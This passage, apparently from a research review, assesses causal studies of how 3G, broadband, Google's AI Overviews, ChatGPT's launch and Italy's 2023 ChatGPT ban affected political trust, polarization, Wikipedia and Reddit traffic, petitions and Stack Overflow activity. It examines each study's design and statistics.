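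Several checks support a causal reading. Guriev and colleagues found that in 452 regions where 3G coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a year, approval of government fell after the jump, with no visible trend before it. The result held with a method that avoids the negative weights of ordinary regression. The older 2G networks, which allowed calls and texts but little browsing, did not reduce approval. 3G also did not reduce confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

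The researchers calculated that their check for earlier trends could reliably detect only a trend whose yearly change was at least half the size of the estimated effect. A slightly smaller trend could have gone unnoticed and produced most of the measured drop within two years. They therefore also used lightning as an instrument, since frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of 3G. This confirmed the direction of the effect, but in poorer countries the estimate was more than twice as large as the one from ordinary regression. They think this is because 3G had a larger effect in the regions where lightning delayed it, or because errors in the coverage data made the original estimate too small.

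The study also shows why dividing a rollout's effect by the increase in use can mislead. 3G made people more likely to have internet access at home, but it also changed how much time existing users spent online and what they did there. Guriev and colleagues warn that attributing the whole effect to new home connections would grossly exaggerate the effect of those connections. The same problem would arise if a company added an AI assistant to phones whose owners already used chatbots.

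Confidence in government can fall without a loss of epistemic health. Confidence fell only where governments didn't censor the internet, and it rose in the least corrupt countries. Actual corruption scandals also affected people's views more in regions with 3G. This suggests that some people became more accurate about which governments deserved their trust. But the researchers lacked the data to test how much of the decline came from false stories, and the parties that gained from 3G in Europe were populist.

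### Polarization among people who were rarely online

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, found that polarization rose more among older Americans, who used social media less, which seems to conflict with the broadband studies. They combined nine measures of polarization from the American National Election Studies, including feelings towards the parties and consistency of policy views, into an index that equalled 1 in 1996. By 2012 the index had risen by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over but by only 0.05 among those under 40. The difference was statistically significant, and eight of the nine measures rose more in the older group. In 2012, fewer than 20 percent of the older group used social media, compared with 80 percent of the younger one.

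This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the internet caused the increase in polarization. If social media had caused all of the increase by polarizing its own users, and had affected users of all ages equally, polarization should have grown at least four times as much among the young as among the old, but it grew about an eighth as much. To produce these figures, social media would have had to affect each older user about 30 times as strongly as each younger one. The index had also grown almost as fast in the decades before the internet.

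The study doesn't show that the internet had no effect. Using people over 75 as a comparison group for people under 40 would give an effect of about −0.33, which would suggest that the internet reduced polarization. But this estimate assumes that polarization would have followed parallel trends in the two groups without the internet, and they differ in much besides internet use. Something else, such as cable television, may have polarized the old while the internet polarized the young. Polarization among the young might even have fallen without the internet. When Boxell and colleagues compared people with and without internet access, the two groups' trends were parallel, but the kinds of people in each group changed as access spread.

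Spillovers could also hide an effect. In a Cato Institute (2017) brief on a later version of the study, the same researchers note that polarized young people could influence older relatives, or push politicians and news outlets towards more extreme positions that everyone then sees. They add that such spillovers, or differences between age groups, would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause. In the later version, whose data run to 2016, the index rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among young adults, a smaller contrast than in the earlier version. Shapiro said in a Brown University (2017) press release that the findings "don't rule out that the internet has played some role".

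The broadband result is compatible with this. Lelkes and colleagues estimated that the spread of broadband raised hostility by about 0.02 on their scale between 2004 and 2008. They didn't think it was the main cause of the rise in hostility, which began at least two decades before most people were online. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that causal studies in established democracies mostly linked internet and social media use to greater polarization, with some contrary results. The internet may therefore have made Americans somewhat more polarized, even though most of the increase had other causes.

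## Studies of staggered AI rollouts and of Italy's ChatGPT ban

Researchers studying broadband and 3G could match each technology's arrival to surveys of people's political views. Studies of the arrival of AI products have mostly used data that websites record automatically, such as visits, clicks and comments. These data don't show whether anyone's beliefs became more or less accurate.

### Wikipedia's visits from search engines

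Google gave AI Overviews to all its US users in mid-May 2024, to the United Kingdom, India, Japan and three other countries on August 15, and to more than 100 countries on October 28. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this schedule to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. The October 2026 version compares English articles with German or French articles on the same subjects, with about 500,000 matched articles in each comparison. It counts monthly visits that came directly from search engines, from December 2023 to December 2024. Germany didn't get AI Overviews until March 2025, and France still doesn't have them.

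From May 2024 on, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. The researchers calculate that this meant about 100 million fewer visits a month.

Wikipedia's public data on search visits include an article's language but not its readers' locations, so the study uses language as a stand-in for country. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only Americans had had AI Overviews, a fall of about 5 percent across the whole English edition would mean a fall of 12 to 14 percent among American readers. But British and Indian readers got the feature in August and many others in October, so the fall among readers who had it was probably smaller.

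Using language also exposes the comparison to events unrelated to Google. Germany hosted the European football championship in June and July 2024, Paris hosted the Olympics in July and August, and the United States elected a president in November. The sports events may have raised German and French traffic, which would exaggerate the English loss, while the election may have hidden part of that loss. OpenAI also announced GPT-4o, a better model that it offered to free ChatGPT users, in the same week that AI Overviews reached all Americans. If English speakers took it up faster than Germans, some of the missing visits went to ChatGPT.

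A comparison with 315,054 matching Japanese articles gives a much larger estimate, a 16.5 percent relative fall in search visits to the English articles. It stops in July 2024, just before AI Overviews reached Japan. From May to July, average monthly visits to the English articles were 15 percent lower than in the previous five months, while visits to the Japanese articles were 1.5 percent higher.

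School calendars could explain part of the difference. American schools close in late May or June, but most Japanese schools stay open until late July, so fewer Americans than Japanese were doing homework in June. The pre-launch data cover only December to April, so they can't show how far English usually falls behind Japanese in early summer. The German and French estimates have margins of error of only 2 to 3 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of comparison language, and collecting more articles wouldn't reduce it.

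Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tested their result with Honest DiD, using the largest monthly change in the gap between two languages before the launch as the benchmark. The German result stays statistically significant if other causes move the gap by up to 40 percent of that change in every month after the launch, and the French result does so up to 35 percent.

The researchers consider this result fairly robust because small movements add up over eight months. If the gap drifted each month by 40 percent of its largest earlier monthly change, the average drift over the period would be 1.8 times that change (0.4 × 4.5), and the result would still hold. However, the gap had moved by the full amount at least once in the five months before the launch. If it did so every month afterwards, always in the same direction, the data would be consistent with no effect.

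Two other checks were more favourable. A placebo test, which treated March 2024 as the launch date, found no significant fall. English had been gaining on French before the real launch. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the loss relative to French was 10 or 11 percent rather than 5.

### Why an earlier version found 15 percent

A May 2026 version of the same study put Wikipedia's loss at about 15 percent, a figure that other researchers have since cited. That version counted all page views instead of visits from search engines, compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and counted exposure to AI Overviews from March 2024, when Google began testing them on some American searches. But much of the difference between the two estimates probably arises because the May version estimated the change in the number of views, and English articles had almost ten times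 as many views as the others.

The table shows average daily views per article, calculated from the study's figures for each language.

| Articles | Before | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Subtracting one change from the other gives a loss of 221 views a day, or 15 percent of the English average. But views fell in every language, and the same percentage drop means losing many more views in English. If English views had fallen by 13.5 percent, as they did in the other languages, English articles would have lost 197 views a day. Difference-in-differences would then still have shown a loss of about 176 views a day, or 12 percent, even though AI Overviews had no effect.

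In percentage terms, English did only slightly worse than the other languages, keeping 83.4 percent of its views while they kept 86.5 percent, a relative loss of about 3.5 percent. As one of its robustness checks, the May version reported a 3.5 percent decline from a model of proportional changes. The October version uses this kind of model for its main results. Measured this way, the estimate rose from 3.5 percent in May to about 5 percent in October, although the data also changed.

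The May version also found the largest percentage decline for articles on culture (19.6 percent) and the smallest for articles on science and technology (7.4 percent). That would make sense if a short summary satisfies someone looking up an actor but not someone studying thermodynamics. But these figures have the same problem of scale, so they are weak evidence.

Even a precise estimate of lost visits wouldn't show whether people know less, since they may be reading Wikipedia's contents in an AI Overview. To find out, researchers would have to test what people know after searching with and without an AI Overview.

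Lost visits could also do harm more slowly, by discouraging the volunteers who write and correct Wikipedia. The economists Michael Zhang and Feng Zhu reported in 2011 that after mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, contributors elsewhere, who could still edit it, cut their contributions by about 43 percent on average. A 5 percent loss of search visits is a far smaller shock, so any response should be smaller too. If contributors do respond, edits would fall first, and the accuracy of articles might not suffer until later.

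### Hiding AI Overviews from searchers

A randomized experiment avoids the need to find a comparable language. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group of 374, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the ordinary links up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw the usual page. More than 95 percent of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

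On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links when they saw it and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent. On searches that didn't trigger one, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66). This comparison works like a placebo date, because a real difference would have meant that the groups differed for some other reason.

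The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page. People didn't search more often to make up for the lost clicks. The estimated reduction is 39.8 percent in a June 2026 revision reported by PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen also found that people who clicked when AI Overviews were present spent no more time on the websites they visited, which contradicts Google's claim that the remaining clicks are higher quality.

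About 42 percent of searches triggered an AI Overview, so clicks across all searches fell by less, about 16 percent. If search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 16 percent in the United States and did not change elsewhere, its total search visits would fall by about 6 percent, close to the German and French estimates. The match may be partly luck, because Google showed AI Overviews on fewer searches in 2024 and Wikipedia may lose more or fewer clicks than the average website.

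The experiment measured clicks and asked people how satisfied they were, but it didn't test whether they had found the right answer. Removing AI Overviews didn't change people's ratings of how easy it was to find information or how good the results were. These ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, since someone who believes a wrong answer will probably be satisfied.

The figures do help identify the searches in which accuracy could change. Out of 100 searches that triggered an AI Overview, 72 ended without a click on an ordinary result when people saw the summary, compared with 54 when they didn't. The summary therefore apparently replaced a visit to a website in 18 of every 100 searches. Suppose the website would have given people the right answer 90 percent of the time and the summary does so 85 percent of the time (both figures are invented). The summaries would then cause about one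 more wrong answer per 100 searches.

But in the other 54 searches, people wouldn't have clicked even without an AI Overview. They would have seen only the short extracts under each link, and a full summary may inform them better. If it raised their accuracy by 2 percentage points, it would prevent about one wrong answer and cancel the loss. AI Overviews could therefore make people's beliefs more or less accurate overall, and we can't tell which from the number of clicks.

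Fewer clicks make it harder to catch a mistake. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults and found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 percent of visits. When a cited page doesn't support a claim, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, almost nobody will find out by opening it.

The experiment also can't measure the effect on the websites, because hiding AI Overviews from 374 people doesn't change any newspaper's income. Showing them to a whole country might, so studying that effect requires a rollout, even though the comparison is less certain.

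### Comments on Reddit

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit's general discussion communities with its adult ones. AI Overviews often cite Reddit, but Google doesn't allow them to cite communities with sexual content, though it lists those communities in its ordinary results. The data cover 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025. The paper counts exposure to AI Overviews from August 15, 2024, when they reached six more countries.

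Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in the general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult ones. The difference between the two changes is 12.6 comments, or 12.0 percent of the general communities' earlier average. Comparing percentage changes instead gives a larger effect, with comments in the general communities rising about 22 percent relative to the adult ones. The choice of scale also mattered for Wikipedia, but in the opposite direction.

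Zhang and colleagues explain the increase by distinguishing facts from experiences. A summary can replace a page that states a fact, but someone who wants to know what it's like to live in Paris may read the summary and then join the discussion. They used a language model to sort communities into fact-based and experience-based, and estimated a gain of 7.7 comments a day in the first group and 17.6 in the second. The extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page.

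The explanation is reasonable and would reconcile the Reddit result with Wikipedia's losses, but the starting date is harder to accept. Americans, who make up about half of Reddit's daily users, had been seeing AI Overviews since May. If AI Overviews bring people to Reddit, the two kinds of community should have begun to diverge then. The researchers report that the communities moved in parallel until August and take this as support for the design, but it could also mean that three months of AI Overviews in Reddit's largest market had no effect.

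Google also began a major update of its ranking algorithm on August 15. If the update moved Reddit's general communities up in the ordinary results, their comments would have increased even without AI Overviews. The American presidential campaign was also entering its final months, and people discuss politics in the general communities, not the adult ones. An election would also increase comments most in communities built around opinions. The study shows that activity grew in the communities that AI Overviews could cite, but it doesn't isolate AI Overviews as the cause.

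The comments don't measure accuracy either. A longer discussion may correct a false claim or give it more support, and some of the comments may come from bots. Researchers could measure accuracy more directly by choosing threads about questions with known answers and checking whether the most popular reply was right more often after the rollout. For comparison, they would need to do the same in communities that AI Overviews can't cite, which is difficult if those communities mostly share pictures.

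The result is more informative about source diversity. Comments rose 10 percent from their earlier average in the largest quarter of communities and 56 percent in the second-smallest quarter. If AI Overviews were responsible, they spread attention to communities that people might not otherwise have found. That is compatible with a loss for Wikipedia, so the effect on one website is a poor guide to the effect on websites overall.

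### Petitions on Change.org

AI can also change what people write. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared petitions from the two groups, both before the tool was introduced and during those eleven weeks. It left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing versions of the tool on an unknown share of users.

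Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49 percent. It also made the vocabulary more varied and raised the reading level by about one and a half school grades. Effects of this size are plausible because the researchers estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions from writers who had access.

They measured similarity much as Aral and colleagues measured the variety of search results, by comparing the meanings of every pair of petitions from the same country and week. On a scale from −1 to 1, average similarity rose by 0.056 from 0.240, or 23 percent. Individual and collective measures again moved in opposite directions: each petition used a wider vocabulary, but the petitions as a group became more alike.

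With only one main comparison country, the result depends on nothing unusual having happened in Australia or in the other three countries. Within the first two weeks, Hamas attacked Israel (October 7) and Australia held a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body (October 14). If the war in Gaza took up a larger share of petitions in Britain and North America than in Australia, the British and North American petitions would have become more similar to each other even without AI. News events are less likely to explain the change in length and vocabulary. The researchers also found similar effects with a synthetic control that included New Zealand and India.

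There was no clear evidence that the tool made petitions more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95 percent interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3), so the tool could have done moderate harm or brought a small benefit. Among people who wrote one petition before the tool and another after it, the second had 25 percent lower odds of getting a comment. But second petitions tended to do worse even among people who never had the tool, so AI can't be responsible for the whole difference.

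Poor writing doesn't explain this result, because independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, by almost one standard deviation in each case. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have been superficial, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have cared less about a petition they hadn't really written and shared it with fewer people. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

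Before the tool was introduced, well-written and persuasive petitions were more likely to succeed, but afterwards this relationship weakened or reversed. Careful writing used to suggest that someone had put time into the cause, and it no longer does if anyone can produce a well-written petition in a minute. Readers who relied on it to judge which petitions to trust would need another clue, such as whether the writer names a specific street, school or official.

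Similarity and signatures don't measure whether the petitions were true or what readers believed. A hundred similar petitions about a local hospital's closure could all be accurate. A researcher could check the factual claims in a random sample of petitions from before and after the rollout in each country. This would show whether the tool changed the accuracy of what people publish, but finding out whether it changed what readers believed would also require surveying them.

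### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

In the rollouts described so far, the company chose the dates and the people affected had little say. Newspapers decided when to block AI companies' crawlers, so the timing could depend on the outcome researchers want to measure. For example, if an editor blocks crawlers because readers are leaving, visits will fall after the block even if blocking has no effect.

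Zhao and Berman estimated the effect of blocking AI crawlers with the method of Callaway and Sant'Anna, using data on 30 American newspaper websites from before AI Overviews arrived. Within six weeks of blocking, visits fell by about 7 percent (95 percent interval, about 1 to 13 percent) relative to newspapers that hadn't yet blocked the crawlers or never did. In a smaller panel that records only human browsing, the estimate was similar, but the interval included zero. The effect was no longer significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no sign of a loss.

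The researchers looked for signs that newspapers had blocked crawlers in response to falling traffic. Before a block, visits weren't declining relative to the comparison group, and a newspaper's recent growth didn't predict when it would block. Of the 24 newspapers that blocked crawlers, 19 made no other change to the file that gives crawlers instructions. These checks reduce the concern but can't remove it, because editors know things that traffic data don't show, such as a planned price rise, a cut in the marketing budget or the end of a big story.

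The fall was also surprisingly fast. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks them, and that people then think of visiting it less often. But in 2023 chatbots answered mainly from text collected long before, so a new block would have had little influence on their answers until companies trained new models, which usually takes more than six weeks.

If blocking does reduce visits, it could affect accuracy more for chatbot users than for the newspaper's readers. Those readers may get the same news elsewhere, while chatbot users lose a source. Researchers would have to test whether chatbots make more mistakes about a subject after the newspapers that cover it block the crawlers. The dates of the blocks are public, so they could compare answers about towns whose newspaper blocked the crawlers with answers about towns whose newspaper didn't, but they would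 have to account for each newspaper choosing its own date.

### Italy's four-week ban

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it on April 28 after making changes. The order is a better natural experiment than the newspapers' decisions because few people had expected it and it had nothing to do with how well Italians were doing at work or how much they knew. Comparing Italians with people in neighbouring countries, who kept ChatGPT, shows the effect of losing access rather than gaining it.

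The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found that Italians' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban, relative to that of programmers in other European countries, and then recovered.

The loss of ChatGPT alone can't easily explain a fall of that size. If a third of the programmers had been using it and were as productive as the rest, output would have fallen by only a third even if every user had stopped working. The researchers suggest that some programmers may have spent those two days looking for ways around the ban, but a large difference can also arise by chance in two days of data from one country.

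In a later study of over 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky separated people by experience. The quantity and quality of less experienced Italians' output rose in the short term, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on suggestions they couldn't judge, while experts had used ChatGPT to save time on work they already understood. The early headline figure didn't show this difference, which an average across both groups could have hidden completely.

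One advantage of using code as a measure is that researchers can test whether it works. But someone can write working code without understanding it, and programming is far removed from most of what a society needs to know. To measure beliefs, a study would have needed to ask people in Italy and elsewhere, during the ban, questions they had to answer on their own, such as what a piece of code does or why it fails.

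The ban was also easy to evade. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other countries and found a rise in Google searches for tools that get around blocks, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, also remained available. The studies therefore estimate the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing it completely. People who can set up tools to evade the ban are also likely to be more skilled than those who can't, which complicates any comparison by experience.

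Research on financial markets comes closer to measuring what people know. The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that bid-ask spreads on Italian companies' shares widened during the ban. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the price at which traders offer to buy a share and the higher price at which they offer to sell it. Traders widen it to protect themselves when they suspect that others know more. Bertomeu and colleagues therefore took the change as a sign of greater information asymmetry, meaning that some investors had become better informed than others, presumably because the rest could no longer use ChatGPT to digest company news.

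Spreads also widen when investors are nervous or trading is thin. Several American banks and Credit Suisse had failed or needed rescuing in the weeks before the ban, and Italy's stock market includes many banks. Comparing Italian companies with similar ones abroad removes the effect of this turmoil only if it affected both groups equally.

Even if the interpretation is right, asymmetry doesn't measure error, because investors can agree on a wrong price. Comparing analysts' profit forecasts with the profits companies later announce is a more direct test because it measures how wrong each forecast was, but it covers only a small group of professionals.

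Surveys of the general public can't be used to measure the ban's effects. Interviews for the Standard Eurobarometer took place in January and February 2023 and again from the end of May, so none took place during the ban. A survey in April might not have found much either, because ChatGPT was only four months old and most Italians had never used it. Those who had were unlikely to have lost a skill in that time and then regained it during the four-week ban.

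## Studies of ChatGPT's worldwide launch

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, so researchers can't compare countries that got it first with similar countries that got it months later. The places where OpenAI didn't offer it, such as Russia and China, differ from the rest in many other ways. Researchers have therefore studied people who had access, comparing a website with itself a year earlier, subjects that ChatGPT handles well with subjects it handles badly, or people who had a lot of use for it with people who had little.

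### Comparison with the previous year

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared the questions posted there between October 2022 and mid-March 2023 with those from the same months a year earlier. They measured the change around November 30 in both years and subtracted the earlier year's change from the later one's. This is difference-in-differences with the previous year in place of a comparison country.

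Suppose a forum gets 100 questions a day in autumn 2021 and 90 that winter, when many people are on holiday. A year later it gets 80 in autumn and 60 in winter. The estimated effect is −20 − (−10), or a loss of 10 questions a day.

The subtraction removes anything that happens every winter. It also removes a steady trend, because a forum whose daily questions fall by two every month has the same decline in both years. But it doesn't remove a trend that speeds up, or an event that happens in only one of the years. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a new rival to Stack Overflow could have caused the fall in questions they found.

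The previous year also has to be normal. The winter of 2021–22 brought the Omicron wave of Covid and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An unusual change that winter would alter the estimate as much as one after ChatGPT's launch, but it is easier to overlook.

### Do people still ask each other for help?

When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, the answer may be just as good, but nobody else can read or correct it. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, shared knowledge can similarly shrink while individuals do well. Several studies have therefore tested whether people stopped asking questions in public.

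In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with four other forums: two for programmers in Russia and China, and two for advanced mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. Relative to these forums, posts on Stack Overflow were down by an average of 15 percent over the six months after the launch, and by about 25 percent at the end of that period.

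With only five forums, a test that treats each one in turn as the affected forum can't give a p-value below 1/5. But the speed of the fall makes a coincidence unlikely. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, then fell by about 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Posts also fell more for widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT had more text to learn from. The comparison was only useful for a short time, because good models soon became available in Russia and China, and models improved at mathematics.

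The two studies differ on who stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by 8 percent, while posts by users with 1 to 100 previous posts fell by more than 20 percent. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. Who left matters because experienced users write many of the answers that others rely on.

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Stack Overflow lost 14 percent of its questions on average and 28 percent by May 2023. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 2.6 percent. *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking* (Quinn and Gutt, 2025) found a fall of about 18 percent among casual users of Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow.

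Estimates for Reddit are smaller. *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities* (Gao and Hahn, 2025) found a decline equivalent to 8.3 percent. *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) found no immediate decline in requests for explanations in communities for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 informational communities with 90 hobby communities. In the informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, a chatbot could supply the answer. In the hobby communities, such as r/knitting, people mostly share projects and photos. They calculated how much the number of monthly posts changed between December 2021–May 2022 and the same months a year later. Posts in the informational communities rose by an estimated 5.1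 percent relative to the hobby communities.

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Posts on Stack Overflow | Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums | −15% on average, −25% after six months |
| Xue and colleagues | Questions on Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average, −28% by May 2023 |
| Gao and Hahn | Posts in 17 Reddit advice communities | Previous year | −8.3% |
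| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit programming communities | Previous year | No decline found |
| Koonchanok | Requests for help in Reddit SAT communities | Earlier trend | No immediate decline, and a rise in one type of request |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Posts in 26 Reddit informational communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities | +5.1% |

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that none of the five earlier studies used a comparison group that covered the same months and that AI couldn't easily replace. This is a little unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose mathematics forums as their comparison group because AI couldn't easily replace them. But those forums are separate from Stack Overflow, so a change in Stack Overflow's rules or popularity could have distorted the result.

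The Reddit result also doesn't contradict a large fall on Stack Overflow. Programmers can test ChatGPT's code immediately, whereas someone with a legal problem may want to hear from a person who has had the same problem. Only Gao and Hahn's estimate directly conflicts with the Reddit result, and they studied a different set of communities.

### How the study can exclude a decline of 3.4 percent

Before looking at the results, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their design could reliably detect a decline only if it was about 14 percent or larger. They nevertheless conclude that any decline was smaller than 3.4 percent. These figures can both be right because the first is the size of decline the study was likely to detect, while the second is a limit estimated from the results.

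The study measures changes in logarithms, where the estimate is 0.050 and its standard error is 0.043. The 95 percent interval is

0.050 ± 1.96 × 0.043

This runs from about −0.034 to 0.134, or from a decline of 3.4 percent to a rise of 14 percent.

The detectable effect is the smallest true decline that would have an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. It is about 2.8 standard errors, which is above the threshold for significance because an estimate can by chance fall closer to zero than the true effect. With the final standard error, the detectable effect is about 11 percent, slightly smaller than the 14 percent expected in advance.

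The low figure of 3.4 percent therefore depends partly on the estimate being positive. If the estimate had been zero, the interval would have reached −8.1 percent, and the study would barely have excluded the 8.3 percent decline found by Gao and Hahn.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis at 66 placebo dates before ChatGPT existed. The estimates for informational communities averaged close to zero, as expected, but ranged from −12 to +10 percent. Their standard deviation was 0.062, larger than the standard error of 0.043. Using the standard deviation instead would extend the interval to a decline of 6.9 percent. This check is rough because neighbouring placebo periods share most of their months, so the 66 estimates are far from independent. Still, it suggests that the limit of 3.4 percent may be too precise, although a decline of 8.3 percent looks unlikely.

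The placebo dates were most useful for six curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions for fun. After ChatGPT's launch, their posts fell by 18.3 percent relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). The average placebo estimate was also a fall of about 18 percent, so these communities had been shrinking at that rate for years. The fall after the launch is therefore not strong evidence that people had started asking ChatGPT instead.

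Communities for emotional support, such as r/GriefSupport, fit their earlier trend less well. They had typically gained about 11 percent a year on the hobby communities, but lost 2 percent after the launch. Some people may have started confiding in ChatGPT instead. But the placebo estimates for this group ranged from −17 to +27 percent, so a change of this size was not unusual.

Far fewer people used ChatGPT in its first six months than in later years. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, posts in informational communities rose 24 percent relative to posts in hobby communities, so a large delayed decline seems unlikely. The rise isn't good evidence of an effect of ChatGPT either, because Google's licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and its introduction of AI Overviews that May could also have affected posting.

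### Did AI write the posts?

The number of posts could have held steady because AI-written posts replaced those of people who had left. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that scores a text by how closely its wording matches a language model's predictions. Such detectors often misjudge individual texts, so the researchers measured how the average scores for informational and hobby communities changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25. If the detector misjudges a group of writers by the same amount in both periods, the error cancels out.

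To convert scores into shares of posts, the researchers had four AI models write posts to match 300 real titles. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.48 points higher on average than human posts, so if GPT-4o wrote an extra tenth of a community's posts, the community's average would rise by about 0.25. The average for informational communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities, which implies that their AI-written share grew by 2.1 percentage points more (0.053/2.48). The same calculation with GLM-5.2, the model whose posts were hardest to detect, gives 3.4 points.

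AI-written posts could hide a decline of 8.3 percent only if their share grew by about 5.1 percentage points more than in the hobby communities. All four estimates are below that, but the upper limits of their intervals range from 4.1 to 6.5 points, so the test makes a hidden decline less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The test is weaker for comments, where AI might be supplying the answers. Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected only GPT-4o's comments. A second detector, Binoculars, could also detect Claude Sonnet 4's, and it found no relative increase in AI-written comments. Neither could reliably detect comments by the other two models, so an increase in AI-written answers may have gone undetected.

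### Political comments on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch and, for comparison, from the same months a year earlier. They concluded that ChatGPT increased ideological polarization but reduced affective polarization.

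The study scores each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on phrases that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, Republicans prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". The score can't distinguish someone who uses a phrase sincerely from someone who quotes it to mock it. That may be why users classified as conservative wrote half of the comments on a forum with a reputation for leaning left.

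The estimated effect of ChatGPT was −0.0030 for liberal authors and 0.0026 for conservative ones, so each group appeared to become more extreme. Wang and colleagues calculate that even a shift this small would move a median comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side, because most comments score close to zero.

The study's regression coefficients show which changes in score underlie these effects. Among liberal authors, the average score rose by 0.0029 from autumn to winter in the comparison year, but changed by about zero (0.0029 − 0.0030) in the launch year. The table gives each group's average score relative to autumn 2021, calculated from the coefficients.

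| Authors | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| Conservative | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

Liberal authors hardly moved after ChatGPT's launch, and conservative authors moved very slightly towards the centre. The estimated polarization comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved much further towards the centre. ChatGPT caused this polarization only if both groups would have made the same move again in the winter of 2022–23 without ChatGPT.

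Regression to the mean could explain why they didn't. Wang and colleagues classified authors by their average score between June 1 and December 1, 2021, which includes the whole autumn of the comparison year. Suppose someone with no political leaning writes three comments that autumn and by chance uses several Democratic phrases. Wang and colleagues would classify this person as liberal, but the person's later comments would probably average close to zero. Both groups would therefore seem to become more moderate in December 2021, just after the classification period ended. This shift would have ended long before December 2022. Subtracting the 2021 change from the 2022 change would then show polarization even if ChatGPT had no effect.

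This explanation is an inference from the published coefficients, not a finding of the study. It is consistent with another result, that the estimated polarization was about four times as large among people who commented infrequently, because chance affects an average of a few comments more than an average of hundreds.

Wang and colleagues instead think that infrequent commenters used ChatGPT more, because their comments became longer and more like AI text relative to the previous year. Those differences also come mostly from changes in the previous year. In the launch year, comments by infrequent liberal authors became 0.2 words shorter, and an AI detector rated them slightly more likely to be human-written.

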